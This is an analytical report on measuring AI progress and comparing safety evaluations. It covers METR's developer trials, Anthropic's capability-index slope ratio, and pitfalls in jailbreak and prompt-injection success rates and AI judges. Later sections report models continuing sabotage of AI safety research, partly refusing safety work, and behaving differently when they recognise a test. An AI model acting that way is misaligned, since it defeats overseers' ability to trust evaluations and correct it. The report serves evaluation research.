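The earlier research was a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers in the first half of 2025. The developers listed tasks they planned to do, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one, and the developers recorded how long it took. The control was therefore a set of tasks instead of a set of people. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with an interval from 2% to 39% longer. On average, the developers overestimated the benefit of AI by 40 percentage points, believing it had made them roughly 20% faster. The trial covered one group using the tools of early 2025, so its error can't simply be subtracted from later surveys. But it shows that people who imagine how long their work would have taken without AI can be wrong about whether AI sped them up, as well as by how much.

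Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. With AI, tasks now took those ten 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the 47 new developers 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable because it could no longer get a proper control condition.

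More developers than before declined to take part in METR's trial because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that might take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Others submitted tasks but were less likely to finish those that METR assigned to the group without AI, and one finished none of them.

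These choices hide the effect of AI differently from dilution, because they keep the tasks on which AI helps most out of the comparison. Suppose AI cuts the time for 40% of a developer's tasks by 60% and for the rest by 5%. If the tasks would all take equally long without AI, the average saving is 27%. If the developer submits only the second group of tasks, the measured saving will be 5%.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speedup. It had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to do tedious work by hand, although METR attributes most of the change to higher expectations of AI. The recorded times are also less reliable because developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long they had spent on each task.

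Each fix METR is considering has a drawback. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to accept the rules, but they would be more expensive. Giving everyone a fixed task would stop developers from choosing what to submit, but the study would then cover work they hadn't chosen. If METR assigned each developer to work with or without AI for the whole study, nobody could hold back individual tasks, but the developers most eager to use AI would be even less likely to sign up.

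When a control group isn't workable, some researchers use records of work done with AI to estimate how long it would have taken without AI. METR (2026) analysed transcripts from seven of its technical staff who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and estimated that it had made the assisted tasks between 1.5 and 13 times as fast. Epoch AI used AI models to estimate how long the contributions of 41 core developers of OpenAI's coding tool Codex would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, the estimate for a day's work exceeded 24 hours on 8% of the days on which a developer contributed, up from 2% a year earlier. Both organisations treat their estimates as upper bounds. Without AI, an engineer would have built something smaller or left it out rather than spend those 24 hours.

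## Capability trends joined to another organisation's data

The baseline for Anthropic's slope ratio is the company's own past rate of progress, which it calculates partly from Epoch AI's data. No trial can measure how fast Anthropic would progress without AI, because there is no identical company to serve as a control group.

### From benchmark scores to a single index

A single benchmark rarely shows a long trend, because early models score close to zero on it or later ones score close to 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks to get around this. It uses item response theory, a statistical method that exam designers also use to compare candidates who sat different papers. Each model has an ability and each benchmark has a difficulty, both on the same scale:

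expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is a slope that sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A program looks for the values of these three parameters that best reproduce all the observed scores. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. A model with an ability of 140 should score 27% on it, one at 150 should score 50%, and one at 160 should score 73%.

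The method is imprecise for a model that scores near the maximum on nearly all the benchmarks. On the same benchmark, a score of 98% implies an ability of 189, and 99% implies 196. One percentage point changes the estimate by 7 points near the ceiling, but by only 0.4 points around the middle. Most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's collection are too easy for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gives as the reason for the large uncertainty in the model's score.

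The formula doesn't fix the scale. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves the expected scores unchanged, and so does doubling all of these values while halving every slope. Someone has to choose two fixed points, as with the freezing and boiling points of water on a thermometer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 when it converts a separate mathematics index to the ECI's scale.

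### Joining the two sets of scores

Anthropic's version is called the Anthropic ECI, or AECI. In April 2026 it covered about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public dataset, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Item response theory works with missing scores, so Anthropic doesn't have to run every model on every benchmark. However, some models and benchmarks must appear in both datasets to put the public and internal results on one scale, and Anthropic acknowledges that few do.

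An error in this link would matter most if Anthropic had tested its older models mainly on public benchmarks and its newer models mainly on internal ones. Suppose its models really improve by 7 points every six months, but the link makes every score from the internal benchmarks 3 points too high. The first model tested on those benchmarks would appear to have gained 10 points in six months, so the trend would seem to speed up where the data changed. The system card doesn't show how the two kinds of benchmark divide between older and newer models.

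The trend includes only Anthropic's models, but other companies' models affect it because their scores help determine how difficult each public benchmark is, and therefore how much credit an Anthropic model gets for doing well on it. Outsiders can apply the same method to public scores, but they can't reproduce Anthropic's numbers without its internal scores.

### The slope ratio

To calculate the slope ratio, Anthropic takes the best-scoring configuration of each of its models and drops any model that didn't set a new record. It picks one of the remaining models as a breakpoint, fits a straight line to the scores on each side, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. The range of 1.86 to 4.3 for Mythos Preview comes from using each of the three preceding models as the breakpoint. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a web page that summarises the method, lists the slopes for the lowest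 and highest ratios.

| Breakpoint | Models on the later line, including the breakpoint | Earlier slope (points a year) | Later slope (points a year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | – | – | about 2.0 |

The ratios fall on both sides of 2, the speedup Anthropic uses as an example in its threshold for automated research. The highest ratio comes from a line through only two models, released 61 days apart. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview a month later with the same capabilities, the later slope would have been about 45 points a year and the ratio 2.9.

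With the break at Opus 4.5, the ratio would reach 2 if the earlier slope were 14.4 points a year instead of 15.5, a difference of 1.1. Estimates of the earlier slope have differed by more than that. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.7, published nine days after the Mythos Preview card, gave the slope up to Opus 4.6 as about 13.6, compared with 15.7 in the table. Anthropic recalculates the whole index when it adds models. If the recalculation reduced the later slope by the same proportion, the ratio stayed the same, but the published figures don't show whether that happened.

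The Opus 4.7 card also reports that Mythos Preview is about 5.8 points above the earlier trend line and Opus 4.7 about 1.0. Dividing these distances by the slope of 13.6 points per year converts them into time. Mythos Preview is 0.43 years, or about five months, ahead of the trend, and Opus 4.7 is less than one month ahead. This measure is more stable than the slope ratio because it doesn't depend on the short interval between two releases, and releasing Mythos Preview a month later would have reduced its lead by one month.

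Mythos Preview's lead is still uncertain. Anthropic's later score for Mythos 5 has an interval of about 4 points on either side. With the same margin, the lead could be anywhere from 1.6 to 8.6 months.

### How robust is the bend?

Anthropic repeated the calculation without certain families of benchmarks and groups of models. It also recalculated the index as it would have looked at each earlier release, to check whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears. The card doesn't give the ratios from these checks. In the method section, Anthropic writes that the removals confirmed the "relative stability" of the ratio, but in the conclusion it writes that the degree of the bend "varies significantly" with the data and method. Both could be true if every version showed an upward bend but the bends differed in size. However, an upward bend alone can't show whether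 progress has doubled in speed.

Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest source of uncertainty. To get error bars, it recalculates the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. The error bars are probably too narrow, because any two of these samples share most of their benchmarks. If the index behaved like a simple average of independent benchmarks, it would vary half as much across these samples as across entirely new sets the size of the original.

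Resampling also can't reveal a bias in the whole collection. If most of Anthropic's benchmarks test coding, for example, the samples will mostly test coding too. Epoch AI's results suggest that such a bias could matter. Three of the four measures it examined showed faster progress, but those three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers and developers can train models on the results. Progress did not accelerate on the fourth, which gives models no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code.

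### What the ratio can show about AI's contribution

Anthropic points out that more staff, better tools and more computing power can speed up a company's progress, just as AI can. The slope ratio measures the combined effect of all four.

If the causes multiply, the observed ratio is the speedup from AI times the speedup from all other causes. At a ratio of 1.86, AI's contribution would be less than a doubling even if AI caused the whole bend. At 4.3, other causes would need to account for a speedup of at least 2.15 times to keep AI's contribution to a doubling or less. Whether the bend came from AI or from people therefore matters much more at the upper end of Anthropic's range.

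People can produce a speedup of that size. Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve and found that two separate straight lines best described progress on its three accelerating measures, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models rose roughly two to three times as fast. The faster progress began in 2024, when AI models were much less able to do research.

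Epoch AI also used a stricter test than Anthropic. It started each curve with at least four or five data points, then judged the curve by how well it predicted later models. Anthropic had two to four models on its later line, and no models released after Mythos Preview to test it against.

A steady trend rules out a contribution from AI only if progress would otherwise have continued at the earlier rate. If research is getting harder, the rate without AI might have fallen from 14 points a year to 10, and AI might have brought it back up to 14. The slope ratio would then be 1, even though AI had made progress 1.4 times as fast. AI could have doubled the pace without changing the trend only if the underlying rate had halved, so the test is better at ruling out a doubling than a smaller contribution.

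### Why Anthropic credits people with the bend

Anthropic gives four reasons for concluding that AI didn't double the company's pace of progress. One is based on interviews with the people behind the advances, and depends on details that Anthropic keeps confidential. Employees can misjudge how much AI helps them, as METR's trial with software developers showed. However, remembering who had an idea is easier than estimating how long a task would have taken without AI.

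Anthropic's argument about timing doesn't depend on confidential details. The slope up to Mythos Preview reflects the work that produced it, so any help from AI came from earlier, weaker models, even if AI caused the whole bend. This is correct, but it also means that a steady trend can't rule out that a new model is speeding up research. Mythos Preview's contribution to research can only show up in the scores of its successors.

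Anthropic also argues that the fourfold productivity gain its staff reported would not double the pace of progress, a calculation Redwood Research disputes. But Anthropic's argument about timing implies that the relevant gain is the one from earlier models. Benjamin Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the median estimate among Anthropic's researchers in February was a twofold gain from Opus 4.6. A twofold gain makes overall progress only 1.3 times as fast under Redwood Research's formula, too little to explain even the lowest slope ratio.

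When Anthropic followed up on early reports of major research contributions by Mythos Preview, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had first seemed, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledges some selection bias, because it concentrated on positive claims. The follow-up could correct exaggerated reports but was unlikely to find contributions that nobody had noticed.

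Anthropic calls these reasons independent, but the interviews and the follow-up both rely on employees' accounts of who did what. The timing argument, combined with the modest effect of earlier models, is the strongest part of the case that outsiders can assess.

Todd finds two other explanations more plausible than AI-driven research. Mythos Preview's score could be a fluke, since it is a single data point, or Anthropic may have increased training compute by an unusually large amount. The model costs about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests to Todd that it is also about five times as large. An increase like that would bring future progress forward, but Anthropic couldn't repeat it with every release.

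Anthropic gave more weight to its daily experience of using Mythos Preview than to the slope ratio when it decided that the model hadn't crossed the threshold. In daily use, the model didn't seem close to replacing the company's researchers.

### The dispute over the anchor

Todd also repeats an unsourced claim that Anthropic set the scale incorrectly. Anthropic supposedly assigned 130 to the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of the original, making Anthropic's scores too high.

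The mistake alone would not have had that effect. The newer version is stronger, so setting it to 130 would lower every score. The claim makes sense only if Anthropic also fixed a second point higher up the scale, such as GPT-5 at 150, because the mistake would then stretch the distance between the two anchors. The table shows both cases, assuming for illustration that the newer Sonnet belongs at 133.

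| Correct score | Newer Sonnet set to 130, no other change | Newer Sonnet set to 130 and GPT-5 to 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 130 (original Sonnet) | 127 | 126.5 |
| 133 (newer Sonnet) | 130 | 130 |
| 150 (GPT-5) | 147 | 150 |
| 160 (a stronger model) | 157 | 161.8 |

With two anchors, the strongest models' scores do come out slightly too high. But in the Opus 5 card, Anthropic names the original (June 2024) version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model that anchors the scale at 130. Either the claim was wrong or Anthropic had corrected the mistake by then.

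The slope ratio is the same in all these cases. Moving every score up or down doesn't change either slope, and stretching the scale multiplies both slopes by the same number. In the last column, slopes of 15.5 and 28.8 would become 18.2 and 33.9, and the ratio would still be 1.86. Mythos Preview's five-month lead wouldn't change either, because its distance from the trend and the trend's slope would grow by the same factor. An anchoring error therefore doesn't affect Anthropic's test for acceleration. An error in the link between the two datasets could, because it might affect some of Anthropic's models and not others.

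### Comparing AECI scores with Epoch AI's

The anchor does matter to anyone who compares AECI scores with public ECI scores. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* lists that model's score as 157, while Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 lists it as 154.1. This gap of about 3 points isn't good evidence of an anchoring error in either direction, because the two indices use different benchmarks and the 154.1 comes from only 11 evaluations. Anthropic itself warns that the scores aren't directly comparable. Taken at face value, the gap would suggest that Anthropic's scores are too low, which is the opposite of the claim that Todd reports.

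Ramez Naam, a technology writer, tried to convert Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's scale to compare Mythos Preview with other companies' models. According to Todd, the converted score was about 161, which is on the industry's trend since 2024. Epoch AI scores an OpenAI model from March 2026 at 160. Todd had heard that the conversion didn't fully correct for the alleged anchoring error. Fitting a straight line to models with scores on both scales can fully correct for such an error, because the line accounts for both a shift and a stretch between the scales.

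Todd initially presented this result as a disagreement between two indices, because Mythos Preview was on trend on Epoch AI's index but looked like six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's. A reader commented under the article that both results came from the same Anthropic scores. Much of the apparent disagreement may come from the choice of baseline, since Mythos Preview is well ahead of Anthropic's earlier models but not of the best models in the industry. Todd notes that Anthropic had been behind on the ECI, so part of its apparent acceleration may have been catching up with competitors.

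### Later models

Anthropic has continued to add models to the index, recalculating every score each time. The number of evaluations behind a new score varies widely.

| Model | AECI | 95% interval | Evaluations | Position relative to the trend before Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 154.1 | – | 11 | On trend |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 155.5 | – | 11 | On trend |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 158.3 | – | 11 | Above |
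| Claude Mythos 5 | 161.3 | 157.3–165.4 | 67 | Above |
| Claude Opus 5 | 162.1 | 158.0–167.3 | 40 | Above |

The first three scores come from the Opus 4.8 card, for which Anthropic used 11 evaluations instead of the 25 it used for previous launches. The smaller set seems to have made little difference to the comparison between models. With it, Mythos Preview scores 4.2 points higher than Opus 4.7, while the distances from the trend in the Opus 4.7 card imply a gap of about 4.5.

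The last two scores come from the card for Opus 5. Opus 5 has the highest score so far, but Anthropic considers it statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5. The interval for Opus 5 is 9.3 points wide, equal to about eight months of progress at the earlier rate of 13.6 points a year. Anthropic left Opus 5 out of the slope calculation because it doesn't count the model as an advance. Including it would probably have lowered the later slope, since Opus 5 scored only 0.8 points more than a model released about six weeks earlier.

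Mythos 5 and Opus 5 can help show whether Mythos Preview was a one-off jump or the start of faster progress. Later models should stay about the same distance above the old trend if the jump was a one-off, whereas the gap should grow by about 13.6 points a year if the pace had doubled. In the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic describes a "similarly-sized jump" above the historical trend and concludes that progress isn't accelerating further.

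The published scores are consistent with a one-off jump. Mythos 5 came out two months after Mythos Preview and scored 3 points more, a rate of about 17 points a year, which is close to the old rate. But this calculation combines scores from two versions of the index. If each score has an independent margin of 4 points, their difference has a margin of almost 6. A doubled pace would take about five months to produce an extra gain of that size, so two months was too short to distinguish it from a one-off jump.

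Anthropic's wording could also confuse readers about the baseline. If progress had doubled in speed with Mythos Preview and stayed that fast, later models would show no further acceleration, even though the pace would still be twice the original. Later models therefore have to be compared with the trend before Mythos Preview, which is the line Anthropic draws in the Opus 5 card.

The slope ratio could stop showing that trend if Anthropic keeps moving the breakpoints to its latest models. For example, if progress ran at 14 points a year for two years and then at 28 for a third, an earlier line covering all three years would rise by an average of 18.7 points a year. Continued progress at 28 points a year would then give a ratio of only 1.5, compared with 2 if the earlier line covered just the first two years.

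Opus 5 is the first Opus model above the old trend, which complicates the explanation that Mythos Preview scored well because of its size. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 stayed on that trend, as one would expect if only the larger Mythos models had benefited. Anthropic describes the picture as "not conclusive" and doesn't interpret Opus 5's result as a further change in the slope.

### Measuring AI's share of the research

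Since the AECI can't isolate AI's contribution, Anthropic also tracks how much AI speeds up its own research. For Mythos 5, it reported only that these measures showed no sustained doubling due to AI. Anthropic explains in the Opus 5 card that the measures combine productivity estimates with data on how staff use AI and how much they produce. The measures show a meaningful speedup, mostly in engineering and less in research judgement, and no sudden change when staff began using Opus 5. Anthropic publishes few of the figures, for competitive reasons, so readers can't calculate how far the company is from a doubling.

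Anthropic reports that, by its index, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% to 26% during 2026. Anthropic's own models rated the work, so a change in how they rate it could raise the share even if Claude's role stayed the same. The company could check this by asking people to rate a random sample of projects from the beginning and end of the period, without telling them the dates.

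The share of work that Claude leads also differs from the speedup it provides. If the 26% took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would be 1 ÷ 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. By the same calculation, the share would have to reach 50% to double the pace. The real speedup could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because Claude needs time to do its part and people have to check the results.

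## Misbehaviour and jailbreak rates compared with other models

Evaluators can compare a model's virology score with an expert's, but there is no obvious human baseline for how often a model deletes files without permission or helps with fraud. Developers mostly judge a model's behaviour by comparing it with other models. Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview appeared to be its best-aligned model to date, and later that Mythos 5 "shows more aligned behavior than models from other developers". Many such claims depend on rates, such as the share of tests in which a model misbehaves, or the attack success rate. The attack success rate is the share of tests in which someone gets the model to do what it should refuse, often with a technique called a jailbreak.

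### What has to match

Misbehaviour and jailbreak rates are comparable only if the models were tested under the same conditions. A developer can ensure this by running both models side by side. If it instead copies an older model's rate from an earlier report, or a rival model's rate from another laboratory, any difference may partly reflect how the tests were run.

| Condition | How a copied figure can differ |
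|---|---|
| Prompts | The evaluator has since added, removed or rewritten some |
| Number of attempts | One try per prompt on one side, the best of several on the other |
| Model version and settings | A pre-release version, or a different amount of reasoning before each answer |
| Safeguards | Filters around the model on one side only |
| Judge | A different person or AI model decides what counts as a success |
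| Scoring rule | A share of attempts on one side, a share of scenarios on the other |

Outsiders often can't check these conditions. Vishwarupe and colleagues say that evaluating a claim about refusals requires the prompts, judging protocol, model version and scoring rubric. They report that developers typically withhold the prompts and leave out the instructions for raters.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give two conditions that together make a comparison of attack success rates meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two rates estimate quantities that make sense to compare. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate estimates its quantity accurately. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail the first condition, however many patients it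 had.

### One attempt or many

Suppose an attack has a 5% chance of succeeding on each attempt. If a report allows one attempt per prompt, the success rate will be 5%. If it allows ten independent attempts and counts the prompt as a success when any of them works, the rate will be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, for the same model and attack.

In this example, ten attempts can raise the success rate at most eightfold. If the attack always worked on 5% of prompts and never on the rest, the rate would be 5% after either one attempt or ten. Readers therefore can't convert a single-attempt rate into a ten-attempt rate, or the reverse, unless they know how success varies between prompts.

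Chouldechova and colleagues found a mismatch of this kind in a published study comparing two jailbreak methods. That study reported success rates of 89% and 31% and concluded that the first method was more effective. But the first method produced 392 responses to each prompt and selected the most promising one, while the other produced only one. With 392 independent attempts, even a 1% chance of success per attempt becomes a 98% chance of at least one success, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better.

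The same problem can affect the baseline for a method. In another study that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, the best jailbreak succeeded on 88% of prompts for an older Meta model, compared with 31% for the same requests without a jailbreak. But the jailbreak had about 50 tries per prompt, while the plain requests had one. The plain requests succeeded on 83% of prompts when Chouldechova and colleagues gave them 50 tries too. This reduced the jailbreak's lead from 57 points to about 5, although the 88% and 83% figures come from different judges.

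Anthropic avoids this mismatch in the Opus 5 card by reporting every model's results at several numbers of attempts. The test measures resistance to prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the model reads. The last column shows what the success rate after 15 attempts would be if each attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed.

| Model | Success after 1 attempt | Success after 15 attempts | 15 attempts, if all were equal and independent |
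|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

The measured rates are lower than the calculated ones, which is expected if some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. With equal numbers of attempts, Opus 4.8 is 2.5 to 3 times as vulnerable as Opus 5. Comparing Opus 4.8's rate after 15 attempts with Opus 5's rate after one would make Opus 4.8 appear 27 times as vulnerable.

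Anthropic itself makes one comparison with unequal numbers of attempts: a single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeds more often than 15 attempts on Opus 5. This is legitimate because the extra attempts put Opus 5 at a disadvantage, so equal numbers would widen the gap.

Results also depend on whether a report counts attempts or scenarios. In a test of coding agents with 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, 0.56% of attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, but 13 scenarios (33%) had at least one successful attempt. When a protective filter was added to Mythos 5, the share of successful attempts fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of compromised scenarios rose from 8 to 11. Both changes may be noise, but reporting only the first would suggest that the filter helped slightly, and reporting only the second would suggest that it did harm.

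### Prompts, settings and safeguards

A high jailbreak success rate means little if the prompts aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed a study that reported success rates above 80% on two OpenAI models for ten prompts about political activities, which OpenAI's policy was supposed to forbid. They judged that answering would clearly break the policy for one prompt, might break it for seven and clearly would not for two. On prompts like these, a model that answers reasonable questions looks less safe than one that refuses them.

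Prompts can also favour one model because of how the evaluator obtained them. For the prompt-injection test, people competed to find attacks on a group of leading models, and the organisers kept the attacks that worked on many of those models. Anthropic warns that the result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't directly comparable with the others, because the competitors had attacked that model directly. In the coding test, an automated attacker was trained against an earlier set of models before Anthropic used it on the latest ones. If that set included Opus 4.8, the attacker had been trained against it but not against Opus 5, which would exaggerate the improvement from 7.03% to 0.56%.

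Settings can change a rate as much as a new model does, and in either direction. In the coding test, letting Opus 4.8 reason before it acted reduced the success rate of attacks from 17.4% to 7.0%. In a web browsing test, the same setting increased the rate from 17.8% to 31.5%. An evaluator comparing two models could make either look better by running only one of them with reasoning.

Safeguards can hide a difference between models. Without added safeguards, attacks in the browsing test succeeded 29.7% of the time on Mythos 5 and 3.7% on Opus 5. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards, none of the 1,290 attempts on either model succeeded. The results without added safeguards are useful for comparing the models themselves, and the results with them for comparing the products people use.

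Anthropic tested its own models for prompt injection without added safeguards, but tested rival models through their public services, which may include safeguards. Any such safeguards would favour the rivals, so they can't explain why Opus 5 did better than all of them. Safeguards can also worsen a score. In deployment, Anthropic sends some requests flagged by its filters to Opus 4.8 instead of Opus 5. Because Opus 4.8 behaves slightly worse, the complete system scored worse than Opus 5 alone on several measures. Anthropic still considers the system safer, since Opus 4.8 is less capable of doing damage.

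### Who decides what counts as misbehaviour

Most of these tests produce too many responses for people to read, so an AI model often acts as the judge. Its mistakes affect the rate as follows:

measured rate = detection rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

The detection rate is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and the false-alarm rate is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Both can differ between models, because models phrase their answers differently. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time on each of two models and the judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly, but the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge detects 76% of real successes on the first model with 16% false alarms, and 90% on the second with 30% false alarms. Reporting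 only the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal this difference.

When misbehaviour is rare, the judge's false alarms affect the measured rate most. Suppose two models both misbehave in 0.5% of tests and the judge detects 90% of those cases. If the judge's false-alarm rate is 0.5% for one model and 2% for the other, the measured rates will be 0.9% and 2.4%.

A judge may also favour models from its own company. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested this with 50 medical conversations, deleting the second half of the user's last message in each. A safe response acknowledged the missing information, and a confident answer counted as a failure. Four models responded, and the same four then judged all the responses.

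| Model | Failure rate with GPT-5.5 as the only judge | Failure rate with judges from the three other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14% | 30% |
| Grok 4.3 | 16% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28% | 33% |

GPT-5.5 came second when it judged itself and third when the others judged it. Part of this change arose because GPT-5.5 was the most lenient judge overall. After allowing for that leniency, Afrasyab estimates that it rated its own responses about 10 or 11 percentage points too favourably, with an interval that includes zero. Across all four companies, judges tended to favour their own company's model. A permutation test gave p = 0.04, the lowest value possible with 24 ways of pairing judges with models. Because the study had only one model per company, it can't show whether the judges favoured their company, their own model or a familiar style.

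Two independent clinicians rated a sample of 50 responses without knowing which model had written each one. One approved 52% and the other 70%, while the four AI judges approved between 66% and 84% of the same sample. All four judges were significantly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other. Adding more AI judges wouldn't necessarily correct this leniency, since the stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of the responses that all four had approved. The clinicians also disagreed with each other on 26% of the sample, so results can depend on which human rater is used as the standard.

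Anthropic's main test of behaviour depends heavily on AI judges. For Opus 5, two Claude models conducted about 3,200 investigations of each model under test, and Mythos 5 scored the results on several dozen scales. Anthropic considers the scores useful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute level depends on which scenarios the test includes. Mythos 5 was also one of the models tested. If it favoured itself, Opus 5 would have looked worse by comparison, yet Opus 5 still scored better than Mythos 5 on most measures. A preference for Claude models in general would matter more for the claim that Mythos 5 is better aligned than other developers' models. A judge from a third company would help check that claim.

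### Testing the baseline again

Developers change their tests between models, so they have to retest older models to keep the comparison fair. Before releasing Opus 5, Anthropic rewrote a test of whether models can run online influence campaigns. The new version has more realistic simulated social networks, refined scoring, and eight runs per scenario and difficulty level instead of three. Anthropic reports new scores for the older models, so the 23.5 points for Opus 5 and 21.0 for Opus 4.8 on one scenario come from the same version of the test. It also notes that older models' results on tests of political even-handedness and malicious coding requests differ from those in previous system cards because the evaluations changed. The earlier cards remain online, and anyone who takes a baseline from them will be comparing results from different tests.

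An outside organisation that runs every model itself can keep more conditions equal. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests leading models, compared a pre-release version of Opus 5 with four other Claude models. It used the same reasoning setting throughout, switched off external safeguards, and retested the older models in the versions Anthropic had released. In one test, each model received a record of work in which it had apparently begun to sabotage AI safety research, and could either continue or stop. In another, UK AISI recorded how often the models partly refused to help with safety research.

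| Model | Continued the sabotage | Partly refused to help with safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.8% | 18.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.8% | 9.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 1.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 13.6% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.1% | 11.1% |

Opus 5 continued the sabotage in 2 of 1,482 cases. If the cases were independent, the upper end of the 95% interval would be about 0.5%, still below the other models' rates. Mythos 5 was roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's own behavioural tests but continued the sabotage 17 times as often in this test, so relying on a single overall comparison can be misleading.

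Even figures from the same organisation aren't always comparable over time. In UK AISI's earlier tests, Mythos Preview continued sabotage at roughly twice Opus 4.6's rate of 3%, which implies a rate of about 6%. In the later tests, its rate was 1.7%. UK AISI had since made its scenarios more realistic and switched to the released version of the model, and either change could explain the drop. Comparing Opus 5's 0.1% with the old 6% instead of the 1.7% would exaggerate the improvement more than threefold.

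The denominator of a rate can also change between reports. UK AISI first reported that Mythos Preview's reasoning didn't match its output in 65% of the cases where it continued the sabotage. The later figure is 5.0%, but it seems to be a share of a much larger set of cases. The equivalent figure for Opus 5 is 1.6%, which can't be a share of the cases where that model continued, because there were only two.

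### Models that recognise a test

Identical conditions don't guarantee a fair comparison if one model more often recognises that it is being tested. Suppose two models both misbehave 10% of the time when they take a situation to be real and 2% of the time when they suspect a test. The older model suspects a test in 20% of scenarios and the newer one in 70%. The measured rates are then:

- older model: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% = 8.4%
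- newer model: 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2% = 4.4%

The newer model seems to misbehave about half as often, although the two would behave identically in real use.

This concern predates Mythos Preview. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic described Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its most aligned model at the time, but also found it far better than earlier models at recognising tests. Mythos Preview also showed both better scores and greater awareness of tests. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a web page that summarises part of the system card, puts the increase in awareness at about 30% relative to Opus 4.6 and attributes it more to how the model phrases refusals than to changes in its reasoning. If that is right, part of the increase may reflect a habit of mentioning tests rather than a better ability to spot them.

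Anthropic tried to measure how much awareness of being tested affected the results by suppressing the patterns in the model's internal activity that represent being tested, then rerunning the behavioural tests. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, another page of the same summary, Mythos Preview then cooperated more with misuse and with harmful instructions from developers, while deception and power-seeking changed little. Its overall misalignment score stayed better than those of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, whose awareness Anthropic had not suppressed.

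This is a good reply to the objection because the comparison favours the older models, which kept any advantage they got from recognising tests, while Mythos Preview lost at least some of its own. Awareness therefore probably explains part of the improvement over Opus 4.6 but not all of it. The argument assumes that the suppression worked. If Mythos Preview could still recognise many of the tests in some other way, its true rate of misbehaviour could be higher than the adjusted score. The result may also not apply to later models. When Anthropic repeated the experiment on Opus 4.7, deception rose more than it had in earlier models.

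Opus 5, by contrast, mentioned that it might be in a test less often than Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 or Mythos 5, and also behaved better. Anthropic doesn't know why the mentions became rarer. If they are a good measure of how often a model recognises a test, the older models had the advantage of recognising tests more often, and Opus 5's improvement is larger than it looks.

But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. When Anthropic examined the internal activity of an early version of Opus 5 in cases that its monitoring had flagged, the most common findings included signs that the model was considering what a grader would accept, even when neither the task nor its visible reasoning mentioned a grader. UK AISI also asked the models to distinguish records of real use from artificial imitations, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Opus 5, which had mentioned being tested least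 often, was right 95% of the time, compared with 88% for Mythos 5 and 72% for Opus 4.7. UK AISI concluded that it couldn't be confident that Opus 5 would behave as well in real use as it had in the tests.

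## Finding contamination in the model's score and in the baseline

Contamination occurs when either the model being tested or the baseline group (experts, a control group or an earlier model) had access to something it shouldn't have, such as the test answers. Contamination of the model makes its score too high and may raise a false alarm, while contamination of the baseline group makes the baseline too high, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed. Most detection methods address only contamination of the model.

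| Method | Access it needs | What a positive result shows | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text search | The training data | The questions are in the data | Misses reworded or translated questions |
| Marker strings | The training data or the model | The model trained on marked files | Misses copies without the marker |
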